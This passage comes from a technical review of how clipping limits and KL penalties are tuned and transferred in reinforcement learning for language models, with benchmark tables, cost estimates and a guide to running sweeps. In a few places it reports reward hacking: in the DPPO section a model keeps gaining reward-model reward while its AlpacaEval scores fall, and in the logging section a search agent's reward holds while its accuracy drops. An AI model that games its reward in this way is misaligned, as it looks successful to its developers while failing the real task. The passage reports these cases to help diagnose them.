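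Both runs did worse than the starting model without reinforcement learning, so the stronger penalty helped by limiting how much the model learned from a harmful training signal. This doesn't show that the task needs a β of 0.05. An even larger β would probably have scored better, up to the starting model's accuracy. When accuracy falls below its starting point at every β in a sweep, the reward or the training method is a more likely cause than the penalty.

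### Raising the upper limit on hard problems

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to prevent entropy collapse, but on very hard problems this can make entropy too high. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it almost never solved, even with many attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. With ordinary training, the model eventually produced some correct answers on about 6% of them. Raising the upper limit did not meaningfully increase this share, and entropy rose sharply. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty failed in much the same way.

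A correct response to a hard problem is unlikely under the current policy, so it tends to contain more improbable tokens. It also has a large advantage. With eight responses, rewards of 0 or 1 and no division by the standard deviation, a correct response has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only correct one and 0.5 if four are correct. A higher upper clipping limit lets these large updates raise the probabilities of improbable tokens further before clipping stops them.

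Qu and colleagues argue that one or a few gradient steps are not enough to teach the model the whole response. Instead, the update moves probability from tokens the model was confident about to some of the rare ones, often words such as "Wait" or "maybe" that can be followed by many plausible continuations. The next round of responses is more random, and repeating the process makes entropy grow out of control. They add that updates on wrong responses from an older policy also tend to raise entropy.

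The rise in entropy is consistent with Park and colleagues' findings. On easier problems, frequent successes lower entropy, and a higher limit offsets this. On problems with almost no successes, there is probably much less of a decline to offset.

A higher limit also cannot create a correct response to learn from. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct one less than 1% of the time. In the other groups every advantage is zero, so the clipping range has no effect.

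What counts as a hard problem depends on the model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in DAPO's training set in 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. A stronger model would solve more of them, so the same data and clipping range could suit one model and destabilise another. Qu and colleagues report that their runs were very sensitive to the upper clipping limit. But their general training settings list clipping values of 0 and 5.0, far from DAPO's 0.2 and 0.28, so their result is a reason to be careful with high limits on hard problems but doesn't show how 0.28 would behave.

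### Larger models and different starting points

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, varied the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.32 on two sizes of post-trained Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved as the limit rose and was best at 0.32, the highest value they tried, so its best limit could be higher. The 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28.

They describe the trend in the smaller model as resembling a scaling law, but two models are too few to establish how the best limit changes with size. The difference in performance between limits may also be small. In their baseline runs, training raised the accuracy of the post-trained models by only about 2%. They compare the limits using smoothed learning curves and don't include a table of final scores.

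Another result in the same study suggests caution about small differences. Liu and colleagues found that normalising advantages over the whole batch could make training collapse with rewards of 0 and 1, but worked well with rewards of −1 and 1. Yet their formula gives exactly the same advantages for both reward scales, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Either random variation between runs or an undescribed part of the set-up must have caused the change, and either could also affect the comparison of clipping limits.

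They also found that raising the limit helped post-trained models but had little effect on the entropy of base models and could reduce their accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models, so a higher limit could change little. However, raising the limit prevented entropy collapse in Jin, Gao and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is also a base model, so the finding does not hold for all base models. The clip fraction is therefore a better guide than the model's type (base or post-trained) to whether changing ε can have much effect.

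Whether a tuned limit carries over may also depend on the type of text. Liu and colleagues found that an upper limit of 0.2 mostly clipped connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", while a limit of 0.28 clipped fewer tokens, mainly common ones such as "is" and "the". Connecting words often start a new step in a written argument, but database queries and tool calls contain few of them. A limit chosen to avoid clipping these words in maths could have less effect on tasks with short, structured outputs, though the study did not test this.

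Kakkar and colleagues used the same decaying KL schedule for two Gemma 4 models that write database queries. The smaller model started with an entropy of 0.40 and the 31-billion-parameter model with 0.17. During training, the larger model's entropy fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 despite the schedule. They say the schedule also gave the best results for the larger model, but they report scores without a penalty only for the smaller one. The 2.09-point benefit they measured for the smaller model may not apply to a model that starts with much less entropy to preserve.

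The smaller model's attempts also varied more, so there was more variety for a setting to preserve. It wrote an average of 6.3 distinct queries in 16 attempts, while the larger model wrote 3.4. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the share of solved questions by 16 percentage points for the smaller model and by 6 for the larger.

Some training recipes work on a new model without retuning. When Khatri and colleagues moved their final recipe, which uses CISPO, from an 8-billion-parameter model to the larger Llama-4 Scout, training remained stable and the fitted performance ceiling rose from 0.61 to 0.71. They also trained the smaller model on maths and code together. Its ceiling on maths was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when trained on maths alone, which is within their 0.02 margin of error. These results show that the recipe is usable in all three cases, but not that its clipping cap was the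 best choice in each, which would take a new sweep to establish.

The same study also found that higher numerical precision in the output layer improved training on Scout, though it hardly mattered to the final recipe on the smaller model. GSPO's published limits did not carry over either, and had to be about ten times larger in this set-up.

### Tasks with many turns

Recent recipes for training agents, which alternate between writing text and reading results from a tool or simulator, often take their clipping limits from maths training. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to improve analog circuits using simulator feedback, follows DAPO in raising the upper limit and uses no KL penalty. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) uses DAPO's exact limits of 0.2 and 0.28. It tested a KL penalty but dropped it after finding no significant gain.

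Kakkar and colleagues also use DAPO's clipping limits, 0.2 and 0.28, to train their database agents. But their trainer makes one pass over each batch of rollouts and sends the new weights to the sampling software after every update. If each batch supplies a single update, clipping has almost no effect, so good results are only weak evidence that these limits suit agents.

Multi-turn training also changes which tokens ε and β apply to, because the text the model sees includes tokens it did not write, such as database results or simulator readings. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* and Kakkar and colleagues both exclude these tokens from the loss. Including them would train the policy to predict the tool's output and would distort the clip fraction and the measured divergence. Two agent runs with the same ε and β are comparable only if both handle tool output the same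 way.

In *A²TGPO* (2026), which adapts the clipping range to each turn, the coefficient for the size of the adaptation carried over between benchmarks. A value of 0.3 worked best on both, and performance was stable from 0.2 to 0.4. A wide stable range like this makes it easier to reuse a value, because the good ranges for two tasks can overlap even if their exact optima differ.

### Other differences between tasks

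Success rates affect the KL penalty as well as clipping, because the policy has to move further from the reference on prompts that the reference rarely solves. With a β of 0.04, the penalty for reaching perfect accuracy is at least about 0.03 on a prompt the reference solves half the time and 0.28 on one it solves once in 1,000 attempts, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A coefficient that hardly matters when training improves an existing skill can therefore hinder training when the model has to learn a rare one.

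Training before reinforcement learning changes this distance. Kakkar and colleagues first fine-tuned their larger model on worked solutions, which raised the share of questions it could solve within 16 attempts from 76.9% to 81.3%. Reinforcement learning without that step left the share almost unchanged at 77.2%, although it improved accuracy on a single attempt. The fine-tuned checkpoint then serves as the reference. The same β now penalizes distance from a model that already solves more of the questions, so it may restrain learning less than if training began from the original model.

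Longer responses can make a KL penalty in the reward stronger, and they give rollouts more time to go out of date. They may also be cut off at the maximum length before the model reaches an answer. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were cut off this way. In their stable runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the share was below 5% for most of training, and on Scout it stayed below 2%. If a recipe fails on a task with longer answers, it makes sense to check for cut-off responses before attributing the failure to ε or β.

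Success rate, entropy and response length also change during a run, so a value tuned on a short run may work best only early in training.

### What would retuning cost?

Testing 15 settings with three seeds on each of three task families takes 135 runs. Khatri and colleagues provide realistic figures for the cost of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model. Their early comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and the longer tests of their final recipe took 16,000. (One passage in their appendix gives about 1,600 for the longer tests, but the main text and the description of the training set-up both give 16,000.) They used 80 GPUs per run:

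| Type of run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 135 runs | Time with one run at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early comparison | 3,500–4,000 | 472,500–540,000 | 246–281 days |
| Long test | 16,000 | 2.16 million | about 3 years |

Even with the shorter runs, this sweep would use more compute than Khatri and colleagues' entire study, which took a little over 400,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* assumes that H800 chips rent for $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the sweep would cost about $0.9 million to $1.1 million with short runs and $4.3 million with long ones. Khatri and colleagues used newer GB200 chips, which would normally cost more to rent. Tuning separately for all six of DeepSeek's specialist domains would double the number of runs to 270.

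Tuning on a smaller model is much cheaper, but the result may not suit a larger one, since the best limits differed between the two Qwen3 models. Shorter runs also save money, but they can lead to choosing a setting that learns quickly and has a lower performance ceiling.

Whether retuning is worth the compute depends on how much accuracy it is likely to recover. If sharing a setting lowers accuracy by 3 points, as in the invented example, three seeds per setting might be enough to detect the loss. A half-point loss would be hard to distinguish from noise, since even the fitted ceilings of Khatri and colleagues' stable recipe varied by up to 1.5 points. When compute is limited, the strongest candidates for retuning are tasks with a much lower success rate or a less reliable reward than the original task.

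## Can the tuning be avoided?

Developers can reduce the tuning but have not found a way to avoid it altogether. Most replacements for a fixed clipping range add another setting. The best evidence for a less sensitive setting comes from DPPO, which limits how far the token probabilities diverge instead of limiting their ratio. Taking only one update per round of sampling can make the clipping range irrelevant, but it slows sampling.

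ACPO and GAPO adjust the clipping range automatically. ABC-GRPO adds limits for cases that ordinary clipping leaves open, and RGRA drops clipping.

| Method | What it replaces | What the user still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| ACPO | one clipping range for all tokens | a base range, a multiplier, the number of token groups |
| GAPO | one upper limit for all correct responses | the lower limit and the largest upper limit |
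| Adaptive KL penalty | a fixed β | a target divergence |
| DPPO | the clipping range | a divergence measure and a threshold |
| ABC-GRPO | nothing; it adds two limits | four limits, normally all equal |
| RGRA | the clipping range | β |
| One update per round | the clipping range | how many responses to sample per update |

### Fitting the range to the spread of the ratios

Because ratios spread out more for rare tokens than for common ones, a single range clips the two at very different rates. Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization (ACPO), the method proposed in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, sorts the tokens of each mini-batch into five equal bands by their old probability, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. For each band b it measures the standard deviation of the ratios, σ_b, and sets

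ε_b = ε_base + α σ_b,

with ε_base = 0.2 and α = 3. The same ε_b applies above and below a ratio of 1.

If κ, the coefficient in the variance lemma, is 0.07, the limit is about 0.39 for tokens with a probability near 0.1 and 0.22 for those near 0.9. If the policy drifts further and κ reaches 0.2, the limits widen to 0.74 and 0.26. ACPO therefore loosens its limits as the policy moves away from the old one, whereas a fixed limit would keep restricting it. The standard deviation is also sensitive to outliers. In a band of 10,000 tokens, a single ratio of 40, about the largest that Liu and Chen measured, would raise ε_b to at least 1.37. The lower cut-off would then be negative, so clipping would no longer limit how far training lowers the probability of tokens from bad responses in that band.

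The researchers compared ACPO with DAPO's separate limits, set to 0.2 and 0.3, on maths, questions about tables, and the Countdown puzzle:

| Task and model size | Updates per round | DAPO | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 2 | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Maths, 7B | 16 | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| Tables, 3B | 2 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Tables, 3B | 16 | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Tables, 7B | 2 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| Tables, 7B | 16 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
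| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 74.4 | 76.3 |

ACPO leads in every row, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, although DAPO did better on the 2024 AIME at both update counts. Part of ACPO's lead comes from its wider limit. When the team raised DAPO's upper limit to the widest value ACPO used, ACPO's lead on Countdown shrank from 2.5 to 1.1 points with two updates and from 1.9 to 0.4 with 16. They left DAPO's lower limit at 0.2, while ACPO widens both limits, so the remaining lead may not come from adaptation either.

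The team also varied ACPO's own settings on maths:

| Setting | Values | Score, 2 updates | Score, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 2, 3, 4 | 40.0, 40.4, 40.2 | 38.3, 38.8, 39.0 |
| ε_base | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 38.4, 39.3, 40.4, 40.0 | 36.1, 37.6, 38.8, 38.5 |
| Number of bands | 4, 5, 6 | 39.3, 39.9, 39.5 | 38.3, 38.7, 38.3 |

The default configuration appears in all three rows, but its score with two updates is 40.4 in the first two and 39.9 in the third, probably because the tests of α and ε_base sampled eight answers per AIME problem instead of 32. With two updates, changing α between 2 and 4 affects the score by less than this half-point difference, so α seems to need little tuning in that range.

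The base range matters more. With ε_base at zero, the limits depend only on the measured spread, and ACPO scores about the same as DAPO. Moving ε_base from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points. In Hao and colleagues' sweep of ordinary clipping, the same change to either limit lowered the score by 0.5 points or less. The two studies used different models and data, but there is no sign that ACPO's base range is easier to set than the ε it replaces. ACPO was also tried in eight configurations on maths, against one for each baseline, which gave it more chances to score well.

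### Fitting the range to the difficulty of the problem

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the upper clipping limit with the number of correct responses to a prompt. Their argument starts from the best policy for one prompt under a KL penalty of weight λ against the old policy. This policy multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(A/λ), where A is the response's advantage. When λ is large, the factor is roughly 1 + A/λ, so a response with twice the advantage should be allowed about twice the relative change in probability.

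Their method, GAPO, turns this into a formula for a group of k responses, c of them correct:

ε_high(c) = ε_low + (ε_max − ε_low)(k − c) / (k − 1)

With eight responses and clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, the upper limit for a correct response is 0.28 if it is the only correct one, 0.246 if four are correct, and 0.211 if seven are. GAPO requires no settings beyond the two already used for separate clipping limits.

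The main experiments combine GAPO with GSPO's averaged ratio. Over three seeds on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GAPO scored 18.0 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.2 for fixed limits of 0.003 and 0.005. It scored 1.9 points lower on the AMC, but its average over six maths benchmarks was about half a point higher. In single runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GAPO scored 1.1 points higher on average.

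Jia and colleagues treat the baseline more carefully than most. They tuned the upper limit of 0.005 for fixed clipping, then compared both methods at larger values on the 2024 AIME:

| Upper limit (maximum for GAPO) | 0.005 | 0.00525 | 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.2 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| GAPO | 18.0 | 18.2 | 17.4 |

GAPO scores higher than fixed clipping at every value of the limit, but its scores vary by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for fixed clipping. It therefore improved the score on this benchmark without making it less sensitive to the limit. GAPO also needs limits on a different scale for some models. Ratios drift less in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers reduced the limits to 0.00007 and 0.0003 for that model.

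One experiment tested whether clipping caused the difference. It continued a run with fixed limits from step 600, when clipping had become frequent, using each method. Pass@256 held up with GAPO and declined with fixed limits, so the decline did not come from something earlier in training.

The rule carries a risk on very hard problems. It gives the widest limit to rare correct responses, and Qu and colleagues found that a higher limit made entropy grow out of control when nearly all correct responses were rare. Jia and colleagues did not test GAPO on such a training set.

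### Replacing β with a target

The oldest automatic method is the adaptive KL penalty from the 2017 PPO paper, which raises or lowers β to keep the divergence from the old policy near a target. In that paper's experiments, scores varied less with the target than with the clipping range ε, but clipping with the best ε scored higher than the adaptive penalty with any target tested.

Colletti and Holzinger repeated the comparison in 2026. They selected ε, β and the target divergence with a sweep on three tasks, including the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, and then used the same values on the others. These are average returns over five seeds:

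| Task | In the sweep? | Clipping | Fixed β | Adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | yes | 1,955 | 2,111 | 2,207 |
| Hopper | yes | 2,598 | 2,616 | 2,236 |
| Walker2d | no | 3,717 | 3,995 | 3,639 |
| Humanoid | no | 660 | 342 | 553 |
| Ant | no | 2,193 | 16 | 159 |

The adaptive penalty was competitive on most tasks but failed on Ant, a four-legged robot. Colletti and Holzinger attribute the failure to using a single coefficient, because one strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples penalises all the others too much. A target chosen on easier tasks may also have been wrong for Ant. In that case, the controller removed the need to transfer β between tasks but created the same problem for the target. Without a sweep on Ant, we cannot tell the two explanations apart.

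KLip-PPO rewrites clipping as a KL penalty, but it still needs ε because the penalty switches on at the clipping limits. The KLip-PPO paper suggests replacing the abrupt switch with a gradual ramp but leaves testing this to later work. The ramp would also add a setting for its width.

A KL target set per response becomes stricter as responses get longer, because it allows less divergence per token. A per-token target avoids this. If the controller measures divergence from a fixed reference policy instead of the old policy, the target limits how far the model can move over the whole run, and choosing it is as hard as choosing β.

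### Limiting divergence directly

Qi and colleagues argue that clipping is based on the wrong quantity. They instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. This equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, where r is the probability ratio. Clipping uses |r − 1| for a single sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of the distance.

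In their example, a token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside any usual clipping range, but only about 0.01 of the probability has moved. Another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 0.19 of the probability. Its ratio is 0.81, so it is not clipped by a lower clipping range of 0.2, which only affects ratios below 0.8.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks a token's update when the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the divergence between the two policies at that position exceeds a threshold δ. Storing the full distribution over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so DPPO treats the choice as having two outcomes, the sampled token or any other token. One version measures divergence by total variation distance, which then reduces to the change in the sampled token's probability. Another uses the KL divergence between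 the same two-outcome distributions.

The table compares how far a token can move before each method blocks further updates in the same direction, at the settings from most of Qi and colleagues' large runs:

| Old probability | Clipping, 0.2 and 0.27 | Total variation, δ = 0.2 | KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 to 0.00013 | 0 to 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
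| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Both versions let the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than clipping does, but only the KL version limits the most common tokens more strictly than clipping. With a threshold of 0.2, the total variation version would allow the fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues warn about. Since both versions did well, most of the benefit probably comes from loosening the limits on rare tokens.

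Like clipping, the two-outcome approximation does not detect shifts of probability between tokens that were not sampled. Qi and colleagues also tried a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens. In a separate run, those tokens covered at least 99.4% of the probability. This version would detect shifts among them, but it performed about the same as the simpler version in training.

DPPO has the best sensitivity result of the replacements. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its learning curves were similar for total variation thresholds from 0.1 to 0.2 and for KL thresholds from 0.05 to 0.15. GRPO's curves varied more with its upper clipping limit, and every DPPO run beat every GRPO run. But GRPO's lower limit stayed at 0.2 in all of these runs. The comparison also left out a version of GRPO with both limits removed for rare tokens, which learned much faster in the same team's test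 on a smaller model.

The threshold also transferred reasonably well. Qi and colleagues kept a total variation threshold of 0.2 for a Llama-family model, abstract puzzles and multi-turn Sudoku, and DPPO learned faster than ratio clipping in most of these tests. However, they used 0.15 for one large run that trained only small added weight matrices, and they capped the ratio's weight at 5 in the large runs, so the threshold was not the only setting.

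DPPO does not protect against a flawed reward. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPPO and a learned reward model kept gaining reward after step 150, while its scores on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, got worse. The reported DPPO score of 80.9, compared with 77.1 for GRPO, comes from the step-150 checkpoint.

### Softening the cut-off

Gradient-preserving methods such as CISPO limit the weight of a token's update instead of discarding the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that, for a single off-policy update, the gradient was about 33 times as large with CISPO as with ordinary clipping, and about 200 times as large with no limit. A cap on each token's weight can therefore still allow very large updates. This may help explain why CISPO collapsed in some of Qi and colleagues' runs, even though its cap needed little tuning in Khatri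 and colleagues' stable recipe.

Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization (SAPO) replaces the cut-off with a smooth gate that shrinks a token's gradient as its ratio moves away from 1. Instead of ε, it has a temperature that controls how quickly the gradient shrinks. Liu and Chen compared SAPO with GRPO on Qwen3-4B. Mean@64 was almost identical (34.6 for SAPO and 34.5 for GRPO), but SAPO's pass@64 was higher (65.3 against 59.4). Liu and Chen did not vary the temperature, so their comparison does not show whether it is easier to set than ε.

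### Clipping the two open cases

Liu and Chen's method, All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO (ABC-GRPO), adds limits for the two cases that GRPO never clips. They consider one of these cases dangerous because, when a token from a bad response has become more likely, GRPO doesn't limit how strongly the update can lower its probability.

The ABC-GRPO paper gives the example of a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1. The token's term in the objective is −5 with GRPO and −1.2 with ABC-GRPO. GRPO's gradient pushes the token's probability down with a weight of 5, while ABC-GRPO's gradient for this token is zero because the objective is flat beyond the clipping limit.

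These are the results on Qwen3-4B, averaged over three maths competitions:

| Method | mean@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 59.4 |
| GSPO | 35.5 | 63.9 |
| DAPO | 36.5 | 69.5 |
| ABC-GRPO, limit only on bad tokens that rose | 37.7 | 67.2 |
| ABC-GRPO, all limits | 38.3 | 70.3 |

ABC-GRPO scored highest, but its lead over DAPO in mean@64 was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Most of its gain over GRPO comes from its limit on negative-advantage tokens whose probability has risen. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ABC-GRPO led GSPO by 1.7 points in mean@64 and tied with DAPO in pass@64.

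This method makes tuning harder. It has four limits where GRPO has one, and Liu and Chen's runs scored lower or crashed when they tried values other than PPO's usual 0.2, which they settled on for all four limits. The baselines also ran at published values, so the comparison is fair for default settings but not for tuned methods. GSPO may have been at a particular disadvantage, since its limit of 0.0004 was about a tenth of what Khatri and colleagues needed.

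### Training without clipping

The simplest proposal goes back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 that has no probability ratios. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, combined it with GRPO's group-relative advantages. Their method, RGRA, follows the gradient

A ∇log π_θ − β ∇KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

averaged over tokens and responses. It has no clipping range but keeps the KL coefficient.

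The comparison of RGRA with GRPO used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1,800 school-level maths problems with about 10% of the weights updated, and tested on nine benchmarks in English and Chinese. RGRA beat GRPO in 17 of the 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. Thirteen of RGRA's wins were on the two Qwen models. On Llama, each method won four comparisons.

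The results show that clipping is unnecessary for some short runs on small models, but they are weaker evidence about long runs with many updates per round. With only one update per round, RGRA and GRPO have the same gradient, so comparing them is informative only when GRPO makes several updates per round.

Carrino and colleagues also found parts of GRPO that they could not remove without destabilizing training. When they trained only on responses that scored above the group average, the smallest model collapsed to very short answers within 20 steps. Training on raw rewards, without subtracting the average, was also unstable.

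Other evidence on removing clipping is mixed. Jin and colleagues' unclipped run matched their default run in mean@64, but Qi and colleagues' unclipped run collapsed at low numerical precision. Both teams made four updates per round. Removing clipping leaves a team with one less setting to tune but makes training more dependent on its software and numerical precision.

### The cost of one update per round

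If the trainer makes only one update per batch of responses, the policy cannot drift from the old one before the trainer samples again. DAPO samples 8,192 responses and divides them into 16 mini-batches of 512. One way to avoid drift would be to sample 512 new responses before every update. The total number of responses would stay the same, but the GPUs would have to wait for the longest response 16 times instead of once. If sampling all 8,192 together took 10 minutes and the longest response in each mini-batch took four, 16 separate rounds would take at least 64 minutes.

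The other option is to use all 8,192 responses in one large update. Sampling stays efficient, and the larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but the model gets one update instead of 16. Matching the original number of updates would take 16 times as many responses.

Teams can avoid much of the waiting time by generating new responses while the trainer is still working, as Mistral and the Allen Institute do. Some of those responses then come from an older version of the model, so the clipping range matters again.

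## How should a sweep be run and read?

Every replacement for a fixed ε or β still requires some choice of settings, so most teams will have to compare a few values. The safest approach is to test the settings in a fixed order and repeat the promising runs with new random seeds. The number of repeats needed depends on how much results vary between runs that differ only in their seed. Recent papers report standard deviations between seeds from about 0.3 to 5 points, so three runs per setting can be plenty in one set-up and far too few in another.

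### The order of the tests

1. Fix everything that changes what ε and β do: the loss, the KL estimator and its placement, the reward scale, the number of updates per rollout, the numerical precision and the learning rate. The learning rate matters because it affects how far the probability ratios spread. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model had a clip fraction of zero at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which the researchers judged too low. Changing ε slightly in that run would have changed nothing.

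2. Find the right order of magnitude. For token ratios, a team could try 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8, and for GSPO's averaged ratio 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. These runs can be short, because a few rounds are enough to see whether a limit clips almost nothing or almost everything. Khatri and colleagues tuned GSPO this way, settling the scale before comparing 0.004 with 0.005.

3. Refine the upper limit, for example with 0.2, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32, while the lower limit stays at 0.2.

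4. Test β at zero and at two or three positive values. With K3 in the loss, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 cover most of the range in recent recipes. If a positive value wins, it is worth rechecking the neighbouring upper limits, because the penalty also acts on tokens that clipping has excluded.

5. Run the winner against the default with new seeds, then repeat the comparison on a second task, preferably one with a different success rate or response length.

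The new seeds in the last step correct for luck, because the highest score in a sweep usually owes something to chance.

It also helps to choose the metric and the final training step before the first run, because a team that picks its metric afterwards can usually find one that favours the setting it already likes. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label problems as too hard to learn, froze and timestamped two predictions before generating the responses used to test them.

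### What to log

The trainer should record the clip fraction separately for the upper and lower limits, because the limits have opposite effects on entropy and a combined figure doesn't show which one is active. It should also record divergence from both the old policy and the reference policy. The other useful signals are entropy, gradient size, response length, the truncation rate (the share of responses that hit the maximum length) and the share of groups in which every response earns the same reward.

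None of these replaces accuracy on held-out problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose reward held at about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In Verma's runs, reward curves also trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. The delay will differ in other setups, but it is a good reason not to stop a run after ten flat steps.

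Normal entropy and KL divergence values vary too much between models for universal thresholds. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The most accurate model on school-level maths had the highest entropy and a fairly low KL divergence, while the best model on science questions had low entropy and a large divergence. The same model's default run is a better basis for comparison.

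Metric names can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues logged a "completion clipped ratio" and interpreted it as the share of updates affected by clipping. It stayed near zero for the two models that wrote 150 to 180 tokens per answer and was persistently higher for the one that wrote 450 to 500. This pattern suggests the metric counted responses that reached the length limit. Anyone who confuses the two could sweep ε when the model needs a higher length limit.

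Entropy is more useful for detecting problems in a run than for ranking runs. Khatri and colleagues trained with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses and found almost identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch did much better on downstream tests.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Clip fraction is zero at both limits | One update per round on fresh rollouts, or a low learning rate | Check the update count, then raise the learning rate before touching ε |
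| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Sampling and training software disagree | Compare their probabilities for identical weights, then raise numerical precision |
| GSPO clips nearly all bad responses | Limits are too small for the gap between the policies | Multiply both limits by ten |
| Entropy falls towards zero and the upper limit clips often | The upper limit blocks rare tokens in good responses | Raise ε_high one step and compare pass@k |
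| Entropy keeps rising | ε_high is too high, ε_low is too low, or the model solves almost no prompts | Return both limits to 0.2, then try easier prompts |
| Reward is flat and most groups are uniform | Prompts are too easy or too hard | Change the prompts, since ε has nothing to act on |
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | The policy exploits the reward | Read samples and repair the checker before raising β |
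| Reward collapses after the team adds a KL penalty | β is too large, or the estimator has the wrong gradient | Check the estimator and placement, then divide β by ten |
| Gradient spikes appear only with the penalty on | K3 gives huge weights to tokens that have become rare | Use the corrected K3 or K2 |
| The model loses skills it had before | The learning rate is too high | Lower it and repeat the default run |
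| Truncation passes about 5% and keeps rising | Responses are outgrowing the length limit | Raise the limit, then repeat the comparison |

Some of these diagnoses are based on little evidence. *Irreducible Supervision* reports reward collapse with a "strong" KL penalty of 0.01 and forgetting in an 8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Other teams have trained without trouble at a β of 0.01, so the collapse may have been caused by the task or by how the code applied the penalty. The table can help in choosing the next experiment, which is still needed to confirm the cause.

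### Truncation as an early warning

In Khatri and colleagues' runs with a batch size of 768, truncation rates of 10% to 15% usually preceded instability. Once performance had fallen, it did not recover without intervention. Their GRPO run, with both clipping limits at 0.2, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as its truncation rate rose. With a batch size of 2,048, training stayed stable at truncation rates that occasionally approached 7%.

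They suggest that the larger batch was safer because enough complete responses remained after the trainer excluded the truncated ones. This probably isn't the full explanation, because losing 15% of 768 responses still leaves 653, and so small a loss seems unlikely to ruin a run. Rising truncation may also be a symptom of another problem, such as the policy's responses starting to ramble. Excluding truncated responses could also bias the update, because the hardest problems tend to need the longest answers.

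A value of ε that leads to longer responses can look worse in a sweep only because more of those responses are truncated. If truncation rates differ greatly between runs, the team should raise the length limit for all of them before deciding which ε is better. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit to about 34,000 tokens in one run, and truncation briefly reached 4% before falling below 2%.

### What three runs can show

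Park and colleagues used three runs per setting when they tested the removal of the upper clipping limit. Within each run, they averaged the scores at steps 190, 200 and 210, which smooths out some of the variation between checkpoints. Their averages over four maths benchmarks, with standard deviations between runs, were:

| Metric | Both limits at 0.2 | No upper limit | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
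|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@32 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| mean@32 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment. For n runs per setting it is

√(s₁² / n + s₂² / n),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. For pass@32, that is √(2.7² / 3 + 2.6² / 3), or about 2.2.

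The pass@32 gap is 2.3 standard errors. With only three runs per setting, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 11 points. This is decent evidence that removing the upper limit helps, particularly because the theory predicted the direction, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The mean@32 gap is a tenth of its standard error, but the interval runs from about −5 to +5 points, so the upper limit may still affect average accuracy. The data are compatible with a loss or gain of 3 points, which would matter to most developers.

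Averaging may also obscure a failed run. Without an upper limit, pass@32 on MATH500 was 85.7 with a standard deviation of 11.3, compared with a standard deviation of 1.2 for the default. Two runs at about 92 and one at about 73 would produce those figures. If so, removing the limit helped two runs on this benchmark and badly hurt the third. Publishing every run's score would show whether this happened.

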